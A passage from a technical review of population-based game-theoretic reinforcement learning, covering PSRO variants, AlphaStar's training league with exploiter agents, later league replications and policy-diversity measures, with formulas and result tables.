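The choice of solver mattered more with three players than with two. A regression over all runs of the parallel version estimates that replacing Exp3, a solver based on multiplicative weights, with projected replicator dynamics cut the summed gains by about 0.40 with two players and 0.95 with three. Raising γ from its lowest setting to 0.4 cut them by about 0.48 with two players and 0.66 with three.

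The PSRO methods won more from fixed opponents, including a random player and a strategy computed by CFR, than neural fictitious self-play did. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that training against a varied population teaches a policy to recognise an opponent's flaws during a hand and adapt to them. If so, PSRO traded some safety against a perfect opponent for larger winnings against imperfect ones.

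### The two costs

PSRO trains a response for every player in every round, often from scratch, so each new network relearns the basics of the game. It also has to fill in a payoff table, which has k² matchups for two players with k policies each and kⁿ for n players. When every player adds a policy, bringing the total to k each, kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ of these matchups are new.

In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that filling in the payoff table takes more computation than training responses. In their example, four players each go from nine policies to ten, and every matchup takes 1,000 games. That round adds 3,439 matchups, or about 3.4 million games, while training a response takes around 10,000. The imbalance depends heavily on the number of players. With two players, the same assumptions give 19 new matchups and 19,000 games, about as many as training the two responses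 takes. In a game where a response takes millions of episodes, training would again account for most of the computation.

### Starting the next policies early

The parallel version used in laser tag saves time, but its lower levels keep changing while the higher ones train against them. McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) found in *Pipeline PSRO* that these changes spread upwards, and that the method almost never settled near an equilibrium in randomly generated games unless they gradually reduced the learning rate. The method also requires the user to guess the final number of policies and provide a processor for each.

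Their pipeline freezes policies one at a time. The lowest policy still in training learns against the equilibrium mixture of the frozen policies. The policies above it train at the same time, each against the equilibrium mixture of all the policies below it. When the lowest policy stops improving, it joins the frozen set, the next one becomes the lowest, and a new one starts at the top. Because each policy finishes training against a fixed mixture, the pipeline keeps double oracle's guarantee if the responses are exact. Policies are already partly trained when they become the lowest, but their opponents were still changing during that training, so ten processors give less than a tenfold speed-up.

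In Leduc poker with three processors, the pipeline reached an exploitability of 0.4, averaged over the players, almost twice as fast as a simpler scheme in which all processors trained against the same mixture. But 0.4 does not yet indicate strong play, since CFR reaches 0.032 on the same measure after 500 sweeps.

McAleer and colleagues also tried Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces whose ranks are hidden from the opponent. Its game tree has roughly 10⁵⁰ positions, far too many for an exact calculation. After 820,000 episodes, the population won 71 per cent of its games against four other programs, ranging from 65 per cent against the strongest to 81 per cent against the weakest. These were the only programs that could play the game at the time, and none of them could beat even intermediate human players. New responses won less and less often against the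 population as training went on, which is encouraging but could also mean that the responses were getting worse at finding flaws.

### One network for the whole population

A pipeline spreads the work over more processors without reducing it. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) reduces the relearning by storing every policy in a single neural network. The network receives the usual observation and a list of weights describing an opponent mixture, and acts as the policy trained against that mixture. All the policies keep training together, so none enters the population half-finished, and each can use skills learned for the others. Two policies with the same target mixture are the same policy, so the population grows only when the solver finds a new mixture worth responding to.

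The main test was running-with-scissors, a game in which two players collect items representing rock, paper and scissors and then compare what they hold. Each player sees only a four-by-four patch in front of it, so it has to infer the opponent's choice from which items have disappeared. Liu and colleagues trained new exploiters against fixed mixtures of policies from a finished population. An exploiter trained from scratch learned to beat a mixture of the first two policies, but failed against mixtures of the first four or seven despite long training. Exploiters that inherited parts of the population's shared network beat all three mixtures, which showed that the earlier failures were due to weak exploiters and that the larger mixtures were not robust.

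With eight policies on each side, the shared-network population also beat populations trained by ordinary PSRO, even when the PSRO populations had twice as many training updates. PSRO still lost when each new policy started from the previous one. The comparison let each side choose its best mixture against the other's population, so it measures the populations' relative strength, not how exploitable either was. *NeuPL* covers only symmetric zero-sum games. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a successor called Simplex-NeuPL also trains against randomly drawn mixtures so that the network can respond to opponents the solver would never have picked.

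### Using the same games for every player

Ordinary PSRO trains each player's response on a separate set of games. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games between the players' current policy mixtures and use it to compute every player's response. With n players, this divides the number of training games by n.

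The saving creates a problem because the learner can no longer try things out. If the current mixture never raises with a jack, the recorded games don't show what happens when a player does, even though the best response may require it. The method stayed close to ordinary PSRO in Kuhn poker, a three-card game so small that the records cover every situation, but it stalled at a higher exploitability in Leduc poker.

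Bighashdel and colleagues tried three remedies. A conservative version copies the current mixture where data are scarce, which is safe but limits improvement. An exploratory version makes players depart from their mixtures with probability δ during the recorded games, either at random or by following the response currently in training. A hybrid version returns to separate training every few rounds.

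Exploration worked best when it followed the response being trained, with δ = 0.5. Over 100 rounds in Leduc, this version came close to the accuracy of ordinary PSRO with half the training games, and a hybrid that trained separately every tenth round closed the remaining gap. Based on the paper's budgets, ordinary PSRO used about 2 million games, the exploratory version 1 million and the hybrid 1.1 million. Random departures helped most at δ = 0.1 and did worse than no exploration above 0.4.

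The paper proves a bound on how much accuracy exploration can lose in two-player zero-sum games. If each response is within ε of the best, no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by deviating from the final mixture, where R is the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs. But at δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the bound is ε + R. No player in any game can gain more than R, so the bound guarantees nothing at that setting, and only the experiments support using it.

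The method also performed about as well as ordinary PSRO in three simulated games of chasing and pushing, where the researchers could only estimate exploitability by training attackers. In each game, they grouped the agents into two teams, so they have not tested the method with many separate players, where it should save the most.

### Doing without the payoff table

Instead of running separate simulations, Liu, Liu and colleagues record the results of the thousands of games a learner already plays against stored policies during training. These records are inaccurate because the learner was still improving when it played the early games, so they use them only to decide which policy to discard.

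The method keeps a fixed-size window of policies, and a window of about 30 worked well in the games tested. When a new policy arrives and the window is full, the algorithm computes an equilibrium from the recorded results, sets aside the policies that the equilibrium uses as one group, and repeats this with the rest until every policy belongs to a group. It then removes the policy with the least weight in the last group. Removing policies by average score could discard a useful one, because a policy that loses to most others may be the only one that beats the strongest. In Leduc, removing policies at random made the results significantly worse.

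Ordinary PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the new method in Leduc. In Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous moves, it took 1.81 times as long with two players and 6.23 times as long with three. The new method was also less exploitable in both two-player games, although in Leduc it was only slightly less exploitable than a PSRO variant that rewards diverse behaviour. Calculating exploitability with three players required too much computation, so the researchers compared ratings from matches, which can miss flaws.

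Part of the gain came from fitting the method to the game. Liu and colleagues added a diversity term in Leduc poker, and in Goofspiel they adjusted the mixture during training, as anytime double oracle does. Neither addition helped in the other game. Discarding policies also means the argument that double oracle must end no longer holds, because it assumes that the lists of policies only grow. Without an accurate payoff table, it is harder to choose the final mixture that a player should use.

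### Policies written as programs

A neural policy is hard to inspect. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write each response as a commented Python program. The prompt contains the rules and either the current opponents' code or a summary of how they play. The system runs the program against the opponents' mixture and can return the score to the model for another attempt. The most elaborate version uses Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which keeps many candidate programs, has the model modify the better ones, and selects by score.

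One test was 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions, many with patterns that a good player can detect. The other was 100 hands of Leduc against three opponents: a near-equilibrium strategy from CFR+ (an improved CFR), a player that always calls, and one that folds whenever possible. The table gives the average winnings and the largest average loss to any single opponent.

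| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Worst loss | Leduc: average | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Programs, simple revision | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Programs, one attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Contextual regret minimization | 164.8 | 16.3 | – | – |
| Language model choosing each throw | 201.0 | 45.8 | – | – |
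| CFR+ | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs beat neural PSRO easily, but neural PSRO is a weak baseline in rock-paper-scissors. It lost to one of the programs by 423 throws in 1,000, while random throws would break even on average against any opponent. Contextual regret minimization, an older self-play method, had a higher average and a smaller worst loss than any of the three program-writing versions in the table, although the best single program averaged 238. The language model that chose every throw averaged 201 but needed 1,000 model calls per game, while a finished program needs none.

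In Leduc, the AlphaEvolve programs won more on average than CFR+ because they took 110 chips from the player who always calls, compared with 62 for CFR+. They won less than CFR+ against the player who folds whenever possible, 42 chips compared with 57. The best program adapts by estimating how often its opponent folds and using this to calculate the value of a raise, so it stops bluffing a player who never folds.

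The model's training data may have covered these games, since rock-paper-scissors strategies are widely published. One experiment separates this knowledge from the contribution of the PSRO loop. When Hennes and colleagues removed all information about the opponents from the prompt, the programs still won 135 throws on average, but their worst loss rose to 614. General knowledge was enough to beat the typical opponent, but the model needed information about its opponents to avoid such a large loss. These worst losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, since the researchers did not train an attacker against the programs.

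### Solvers found by a language model

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a better meta-strategy solver. AlphaEvolve started with the uniform solver's code, rewrote it, and kept versions that gave low exploitability in four small games. The solver could use one rule for the mixture that responses train against and another for the mixture being evaluated.

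The winning code used regret matching, which weights each policy by how much better it would have done than the mixture. It also included a pull towards the best single policy, a bonus for rarely used policies and several schedules that changed these settings over time. When the researchers removed parts one by one, they found that regret matching was essential, but that removing either the pull towards the best policy or the schedules slightly improved results on games outside the search.

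They therefore wrote a much simpler solver, projection matching, which compares each policy's payoff with the plain average over the population. Regret matching uses the average under the current mixture instead. Suppose three policies earn 0.6, 0.4 and −1 against an opponent who does not change. The plain average is 0, so the first two policies beat it by 0.6 and 0.4 at every step and keep 60 and 40 per cent of the weight. Ordinary regret matching starts with the same weights but moves to about 71 and 29 per cent at the next step, and continues to shift weight towards the first policy. Like Lanctot and colleagues' floor, the new solver keeps training responses against good policies that are not the best, but unlike the floor, it drops the poor ones.

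Li and colleagues compared both solvers with five older ones on 18 games, including versions of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice, Blotto and Battleship. The older solvers were uniform, Nash, projected replicator dynamics, regret matching and AlphaRank, which ranks policies by an evolutionary process. After 100 rounds, each new solver was among the top three in every game and had the lowest exploitability in 12. On the 14 games not used in the search, the simple solver's exploitability was typically about 13 per cent lower than that of the original code.

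These results come from a single run of the search, and most of the test games belong to the same families as the four used in the search. Neither solver has a proof of convergence. The experiments used exact best responses and exact payoffs, in games with fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations. PSRO is meant for games where neither is available, and nobody has yet shown that the new solvers keep their advantage there.

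## AlphaStar's training league in StarCraft II

PSRO trains a response, freezes it and moves on to the next one, whereas the system that produced AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, searched for flaws throughout training. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a league of twelve agents that trained side by side for 44 days, three meant to become strong all-round players and nine meant to find weaknesses.

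In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only what their own units can see. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies. A game lasts about ten minutes, and an agent has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

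### Starting from human games

An agent rarely finds a new strategy in this game by trial and error alone. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units loses more often if it starts building aircraft before it knows how to use them, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to take thousands of suitable actions in a row by chance.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate human players by predicting their actions. They used 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of players, then 16,000 games won by much stronger ones. Every agent in the league started as a copy of this network.

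Human play also influenced the later training. Agents received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the supervised agent. The main agents sometimes received an extra reward for following the opening and unit choices from a randomly drawn human game.

### Main agents and exploiters

For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system regularly stored frozen copies of all of them, and had stored almost 900 by the end of training.

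| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Current main agents (35%), all stored players (50%), stored players it struggles with (15%) | Current main agents | All stored players |
| **When a copy is stored** | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
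| **Reset to the supervised agent** | Never | Each time a copy is stored | With 25% probability each time a copy is stored |

A main agent has to play well against every agent in the league. It plays 15 per cent of its games against old main agents that it can no longer beat and past main exploiters, to guard against forgetting how to beat earlier opponents. If there are no such opponents, it plays those games against the current main agents instead.

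A main exploiter only has to find a strategy that beats the current main agents. An exploiter that never wins has nothing to learn from, a problem Timbers and colleagues met in chess. So when a main exploiter wins fewer than 20 per cent of its games, it also practises against older copies of the main agents that are closer to its own level.

League exploiters look for strategies that no stored player can counter. Such a strategy may itself be easy to beat, since no main exploiter searches for its weaknesses.

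Vinyals and colleagues reset the exploiters to keep them varied. An exploiter that carried on training would start from its last successful trick, which the main agents would by then be learning to counter. After a reset, it starts again from the full range of human strategies and may settle on a different one, but it has to catch up quickly with main agents that have been training for weeks. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who later tried to repeat the work with less computing power in *TStarBot-X*, estimate that AlphaStar's main exploiters were reset about once a day and its league exploiters about every two days.

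### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play draws opponents from all stored players with equal probability, which wastes many games on players that the learner already beats. The league uses a variant that favours difficult opponents. If A is the learner and B is a stored player, the probability of choosing B is

P(B) = f(A's win rate against B) / Σ over all stored players C of f(A's win rate against C)

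The usual choice of f is (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the win rate and a larger positive p favours the hardest opponents more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use x(1 − x) instead, which is largest for evenly matched opponents.

Suppose the learner wins 90 per cent of its games against one stored player, 50 per cent against another and 20 per cent against a third. For p = 1, the three values of f are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which sum to 1.4, so the third player gets 0.8/1.4 = 57 per cent of the games.

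| Learner's win rate | Equal probability | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The rule matters most when one rare strategy beats the learner. Suppose the learner beats 99 stored players 95 per cent of the time each, but beats one exploiter only 5 per cent of the time. Its average win rate is 94 per cent, so a learner trained only to maximize its average could keep losing to the exploiter. Choosing opponents with equal probability would give the exploiter 1 per cent of the games, while the prioritized rule gives it 16 per cent when p = 1 and 78 per cent when p = 2. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximizing the learner's worst result rather than its average.

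### How the league differs from PSRO

PSRO and the AlphaStar league both keep a population and a table of results between its members. PSRO computes its training mixtures from the table, while the league uses it only to arrange matches. Each agent in the league has its own mixture of opponents, based on its own win rates, and the league computes no equilibrium during training.

Storing duplicates therefore increases the share of games played against an opponent. If the league in the example stored a second copy of the hardest opponent, games against the two copies would make up 83 per cent of the total under (1 − x)², up from 71 per cent with one copy. By contrast, in an equilibrium of the restricted game, a duplicate can share the original's weight but does not increase the total.

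PSRO returns a mixture of stored policies, while the league keeps training the same main agent throughout. This single network has to handle every opponent. It can still vary its play because it samples its actions from a probability distribution, but double oracle's guarantee does not carry over to the league.

An earlier version of AlphaStar was closer to PSRO in this respect. According to DeepMind (2019), the agents that played professionals came from a Nash distribution over the league. For the final version, Vinyals and colleagues computed such distributions only to analyse the training. At each point in training, most of the weight fell on recent players, which suggests that the main agents were not cycling through the same strategies.

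Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each part of AlphaStar in smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. They gave the resulting agents Elo ratings, where a higher rating means more wins against a fixed set of test opponents. A bot that does nothing scores 0, and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

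Main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters too raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues, with each using its equilibrium mixture of stored players. This score, which reflects how exploitable a league is, rose from 6 to 35 and then to 62 per cent with the same additions. The Elo comparison may somewhat overstate the exploiters' benefit, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, and agents that had trained with league exploiters were better prepared for them.

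Without exploiters, the choice of opponents had these effects:

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent trained with plain self-play achieved almost the best rating but lost the ability to beat some of its predecessors. Adding past versions as training opponents stopped this forgetting without lowering the rating. Prioritizing among past opponents, instead of sampling them with equal probability, improved the rating by 130 points but made almost no difference to forgetting.

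Human data had a larger effect than any choice about the league. An agent trained without it scored 149, below the built-in "very easy" bot at 418. The supervised agent scored 936 before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from that starting point, with no constraint to stay close to human play, raised the score to only 1,020. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following human openings raised it to 1,540. The exploiters therefore searched for flaws mostly with strategies close to human ones, which helps against human opponents but may leave more unusual weaknesses undiscovered.

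### Results on the public ladder

The final agents played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service. Vinyals and colleagues limited how fast the agents could act and made them use a camera view like a human player's. The agents won 61 of 90 games against opponents matched to their level. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. These ratings placed them above 99.8 per cent of ranked players and in Grandmaster, the top division. The supervised agent had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of players.

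Because AlphaStar played anonymously, opponents could not study it over many games. The matches were therefore a fair test of its general strength but poorly suited to finding flaws. The researchers acknowledge that the matches do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

The AlphaStar researchers' evidence on robustness comes from agents they trained themselves. They trained 17 validation agents to follow particular human strategies, such as an early attack with defensive cannons, and kept them out of the league. The main agents beat a growing share of these agents as training went on. The main exploiters also became less successful, which the researchers take as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. But an exploiter can also fail because it has had too little training since its last reset. Han and colleagues note that AlphaStar's main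 exploiters could rarely catch up with its main agents later in training, and conclude that the computing power should have gone elsewhere.

Each of the twelve agents used 32 of Google's machine-learning chips and played 16,000 games at once, for a total of 384 chips and 192,000 games. Han and colleagues put the number of ordinary processor cores at 50,400.

### TStarBot-X: a league with less computing power

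Han and colleagues at Tencent tried the same training method on 144 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores. Their system generated games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. They made the task easier by training only Zerg against Zerg on a single map and leaving out the camera restriction.

A faithful copy of the league failed at this scale. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit. Training the exploiters for as many steps between resets as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days per period. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to threaten the main agent, which was never reset.

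The researchers dealt with this by changing where exploiters restart. They made six extra versions of the supervised agent, each tuned on human games that featured one unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from those. They also let an exploiter continue from an earlier one that had won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent, since it still had a promising line of attack. If none qualified, the new exploiter started from its supervised model. This kept the exploiters competitive but gave up some of the variety that regular resets provide.

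In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used many more kinds of unit than those in the copied league and produced a stronger main agent. Penalizing the agent for diverging too far from its version from about 12 hours earlier brought a larger improvement, though this change had little to do with finding flaws. Han and colleagues also wrote a few rules by hand, such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft, and trained the main agent to follow them.

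After 57 days, the agent beat two players from Master, the division below Grandmaster, 11–0 and 13–0. It also beat two Grandmasters, 7–0 and 4–1. The two Masters normally played other races, so their lopsided losses are weaker evidence of the agent's skill. The Grandmaster who won a game thought the agent was bad at handling several fights at once.

Han and colleagues distinguish the diversity of a league from the diversity of the agent it produces. They examined AlphaStar's public games and found that it built the same four kinds of combat unit in every Zerg-versus-Zerg match. Training against diverse opponents had not made its play diverse in that match-up, though a player with a narrow repertoire can still be hard to beat.

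### Minimax Exploiter: using the victim's own estimates

Another way to help exploiters catch up is to give them more information. An exploiter normally learns only at the end of a game whether its approach worked. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, add a signal at every step, taken from the main agent's own network. That network contains an estimate Q of the reward the main agent expects from each action. The exploiter's reward becomes

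r − αγ × max over a of Q(s′, a)

where r is the ordinary reward, s′ is the main agent's next situation, γ is the usual discount for later rewards and α is a small weight. With α = 0.01 and γ close to 1, reaching a situation that the main agent values at +5 costs the exploiter about 0.05, and reaching one that it values at −5 earns about 0.05. The researchers then shift the added term so that it is never positive, since otherwise an exploiter might prolong a game to collect it.

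The method needs access to the victim's network, whose estimates can be misleading. In the board game Connect 4, an exploiter that relied entirely on a weak opponent's estimates failed to learn, while one that gave them a small weight learned faster than an ordinary exploiter. The signal may also steer exploiters towards weaknesses the main agent already recognises. An exploiter gets no bonus for reaching a position that the main agent wrongly considers safe, although this is the kind of flaw that is most important to find.

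The largest test used For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a league of one main agent and one exploiter. Bairamian and colleagues counted how often an exploiter reached an 85 per cent win rate against the frozen main agent. Over 100 hours, this happened 16 times with the new reward and 13 times with the ordinary one. They also took the best main agents from 24-hour runs and had them fight 1,000 duels per pairing. The agent trained with new-reward exploiters won 80 per cent of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. It won 70 and 66 per cent against agents whose exploiters had received hand-designed rewards for avoiding or landing hits.

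The duels show only that this agent was the strongest of the four, although the researchers call it the most robust. Testing robustness would require training new exploiters against each finished agent.

### New exploiters in Street Fighter

Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, ran that test on agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players control the same character, Ryu, and the agents see only the screen. The researchers compared three population methods: a league, PSRO and fictitious self-play. They also tested two simpler methods that train only a pair of agents against each other, either at the same speed (independent learning) or with one learning much more slowly (two-timescale learning). All five methods started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

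The researchers then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. They did this separately for the left and right sides of the screen, and the table gives the results in that order.

| Method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |
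| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Starting policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1,395 / 1,541 | – |

In an evenly matched game, a perfect opponent would win only about half its games against an equilibrium policy. All these agents were therefore close to as exploitable as they could be. Li and colleagues conclude that league and PSRO training improved robustness. Both did improve on the starting policy, but independent learning did about as well with a fourteenth of the league's training steps, and the differences between these methods are no larger than the variation between runs.

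The league's agents, however, had far higher Elo ratings than those from independent learning, and the league's left-side agent was the only one rated above the built-in opponent. Population training made the agents better at beating the opponents in the comparison without making them much harder for a new opponent to beat. Results inside the league would not have shown this weakness either. At one stage of training that Li and colleagues show, the current left-side main agent had a high win rate against every right-side player in the league except the current main agent.

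Win rates this close to 100 per cent may hide large differences in how much training an exploiter needs to beat each agent. Timbers and colleagues found such a difference when they gave their Go agent more search. The league was also far smaller than AlphaStar's. It ran on one server with eight graphics processors and had no human games to learn from, so the result cannot show how AlphaStar would have fared in the same test.

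However, human players could beat the trained agents fairly consistently by staying defensive and adding well-timed low kicks. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, repeats the Street Fighter results unchanged and still describes closing the gap to equilibrium play as a challenge for future research.

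## Selecting policies for diversity in Blotto, poker and chess

AlphaStar's league got its variety indirectly, by resetting exploiters and starting them from human play. Other researchers have added an explicit reward for differing from the policies already stored, hoping that a more varied population will have fewer weaknesses for opponents to exploit. The outcome depends heavily on how they measure difference, and several reasonable-looking measures reward adding policies that don't make the population any harder to exploit.

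Many of the tests use Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide a budget of coins among several areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Blotto has many cycles. For example, with ten coins and three areas, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0).

### Effective diversity and the rectified Nash rule

Balduzzi and colleagues describe each policy by its payoffs against every policy in the population. In rock-paper-scissors, rock's payoff profile is (0, −1, 1) against rock, paper and scissors. A player who mixes policies gets a mixture of their profiles in the same proportions. Balduzzi and colleagues call the set of all mixtures a population can produce its gamescape. Adding a second copy of scissors to the population does not enlarge this set.

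Effective diversity measures how strongly the best policies in a population beat each other. If pᵢ is the weight of policy i in the equilibrium of the restricted game, and Aᵢⱼ is its payoff against policy j, then

effective diversity = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0)

In rock-paper-scissors, each of the nine pairings has weight 1/9 and three of them are wins worth 1, so the total is 1/3. A population of one policy scores 0, since a policy ties with itself. A population in which one policy beats all the rest also scores 0, because the equilibrium then uses only that policy.

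To increase effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues changed which opponents PSRO trains against. Their rule, rectified Nash, trains a new version of each policy in the equilibrium mixture, but only against members of the mixture that the policy already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, rock trains against rock and scissors but not paper. This is nearly the reverse of AlphaStar's rule, which favours opponents that the learner loses to. They argue that training rock against paper would make rock more like scissors, and that if every policy corrected its weakness this way, the population would cover fewer profiles.

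They also wanted more than an equilibrium, because a population with a wider range of strong policies can win more from a flawed opponent.

The researchers tested the rule in Blotto with three areas and ten coins, and in a related continuous game where players place servers to attract customers. They compared two populations by letting each side choose its best mixture against the other's policies. With equal training, rectified Nash beat the Nash solver, the uniform solver and self-play across a wide range of budgets, which did not count the games needed to fill in the payoff table. Self-play was at a disadvantage because it used only its final policy. When the researchers let it keep all its earlier versions, it slightly outperformed the Nash and uniform solvers in Blotto, so their lead over self-play in that game came from storing policies.

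A population can win such comparisons and still be exploitable. McAleer, Fox and colleagues devised a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that earns 2/5 against each of the other three. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses it to show how rectified Nash gets stuck. Suppose the population holds rock, paper and scissors. Against an equal mixture of all three, the fourth action earns 2/5 and the others earn 0, so ordinary PSRO finds it. Under the rectified rule, rock trains against an equal mixture of rock and scissors, where another copy of rock earns 1/2 and the fourth action earns only 2/5. The same holds for paper and scissors, so the search stops with a population that loses 2/5 per game to the fourth action.

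In this game too, the diversity score falls when the population improves. Adding the fourth action to the three-action population makes it unexploitable but lowers its score from 1/3 to 0, because the equilibrium then uses a single policy.

Balduzzi and colleagues also mention that their rule, rectified Nash, can fail if every policy has a weakness that no other policy shares. It then fills the population with specialists that each beat only one opponent.

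### Expected cardinality

Perez Nieves and colleagues replaced effective diversity with a measure that also counts policies outside the equilibrium, since a weak policy may handle a rare opponent or lead to a stronger policy later. They based it on a determinantal point process, which draws a random subset of the population in which similar policies seldom appear together. The population's diversity is the average size of that subset, called the expected cardinality.

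Let M be the payoff table, with one row per policy, and let L = MMᵀ. Each entry of L is large when two policies have similar payoff profiles. The probability of drawing a subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to its members, which leads to the formula

expected cardinality = trace(I − (L + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix.

If two policies have identical profiles of length 1, the empty subset and the two subsets with one policy each have a determinant of 1, while the subset with both has a determinant of 0. The first three subsets are equally likely, so the average size is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. If the two profiles are perpendicular instead, the subset with both policies also has a determinant of 1, and the average size is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2)/4 = 1. With only one policy, the average size is 1/2, so adding an exact duplicate still raises it by 1/6, while adding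 a policy with a perpendicular profile raises it by 1/2.

Unlike a count of linearly independent profiles, this measure distinguishes large differences from small ones. Two policies that play rock 99 and 98 per cent of the time may have independent profiles, but the second adds little to the expected cardinality. The expected cardinality also depends on the units of payoff. For rock-paper-scissors, it is 1.5 when a win is worth 1 and almost 2 when a win is worth 10, so changing the units alters the balance between the diversity bonus and the payoff.

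Each new policy maximizes the sum of its payoff against the opponents' mixture and a constant times the expected cardinality of the enlarged population. The researchers prove that adding such a policy always enlarges the gamescape. They tested the method on payoff tables from 28 games, including one with 888 StarCraft policies from AlphaStar's development. That table reduces StarCraft to a single decision, in which each player picks one of the 888 policies or a mixture of them. The method reached the lowest exploitability of any method compared while using fewer than 50 policies. Its exploitability came close to zero in almost all 28 games. In Blotto, it was less exploitable than ordinary PSRO or rectified Nash.

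An algorithm can look up results in such a table instead of training a network against every mixture. Later researchers left this method out of their football and poker experiments because it relied on evolutionary updates that would not scale to larger games.

### Behavioural and response diversity

Liu and colleagues, who distinguished behavioural from response diversity, turned each into a bonus. The behavioural bonus compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the new policy and under the existing mixture. Because a large game has too many combinations to count, they trained a network to predict the output of a second, randomly initialised network in situations that the existing policies reach. The predictions are poor in unfamiliar situations, and the new policy earns extra reward in proportion to the error.

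The response bonus is the squared distance between the new policy's payoff profile and the nearest mixture of existing profiles. If both players have only rock and paper, rock's profile against those two policies is (0, −1) and paper's is (1, 0). Scissors has the profile (−1, 1), and the nearest mixture of the other two profiles is (0.5, −0.5), so the squared distance is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5. This large bonus favors adding scissors, the policy missing from the population.

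However, a policy can also earn the bonus by losing in a new way. In the game with twig, the action that loses to rock, paper and scissors, twig's profile is (−1, −1, −1) once both players have the other three actions. The nearest mixture of existing profiles is (0, 0, 0), so twig earns a bonus of 3 even though it is of no use to the population. Liu and colleagues noticed that the response bonus can push a badly initialised policy towards lower payoffs, so they first train each policy for payoff and new behaviour, then apply the response bonus.

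In one of their test games, players choose points on a plane with several peaks and need to cover all the peaks to avoid being exploited. The researchers added the bonuses to Pipeline PSRO, which trains several policies in parallel.

| Method | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| PSRO | 0.547 |
| Rectified Nash | 0.549 |
| Expected cardinality | 0.132 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 0.132 |
| Pipeline PSRO, response bonus | 0.138 |
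| Pipeline PSRO, behavioural bonus | 0.411 |
| Pipeline PSRO, both bonuses | 0.133 |

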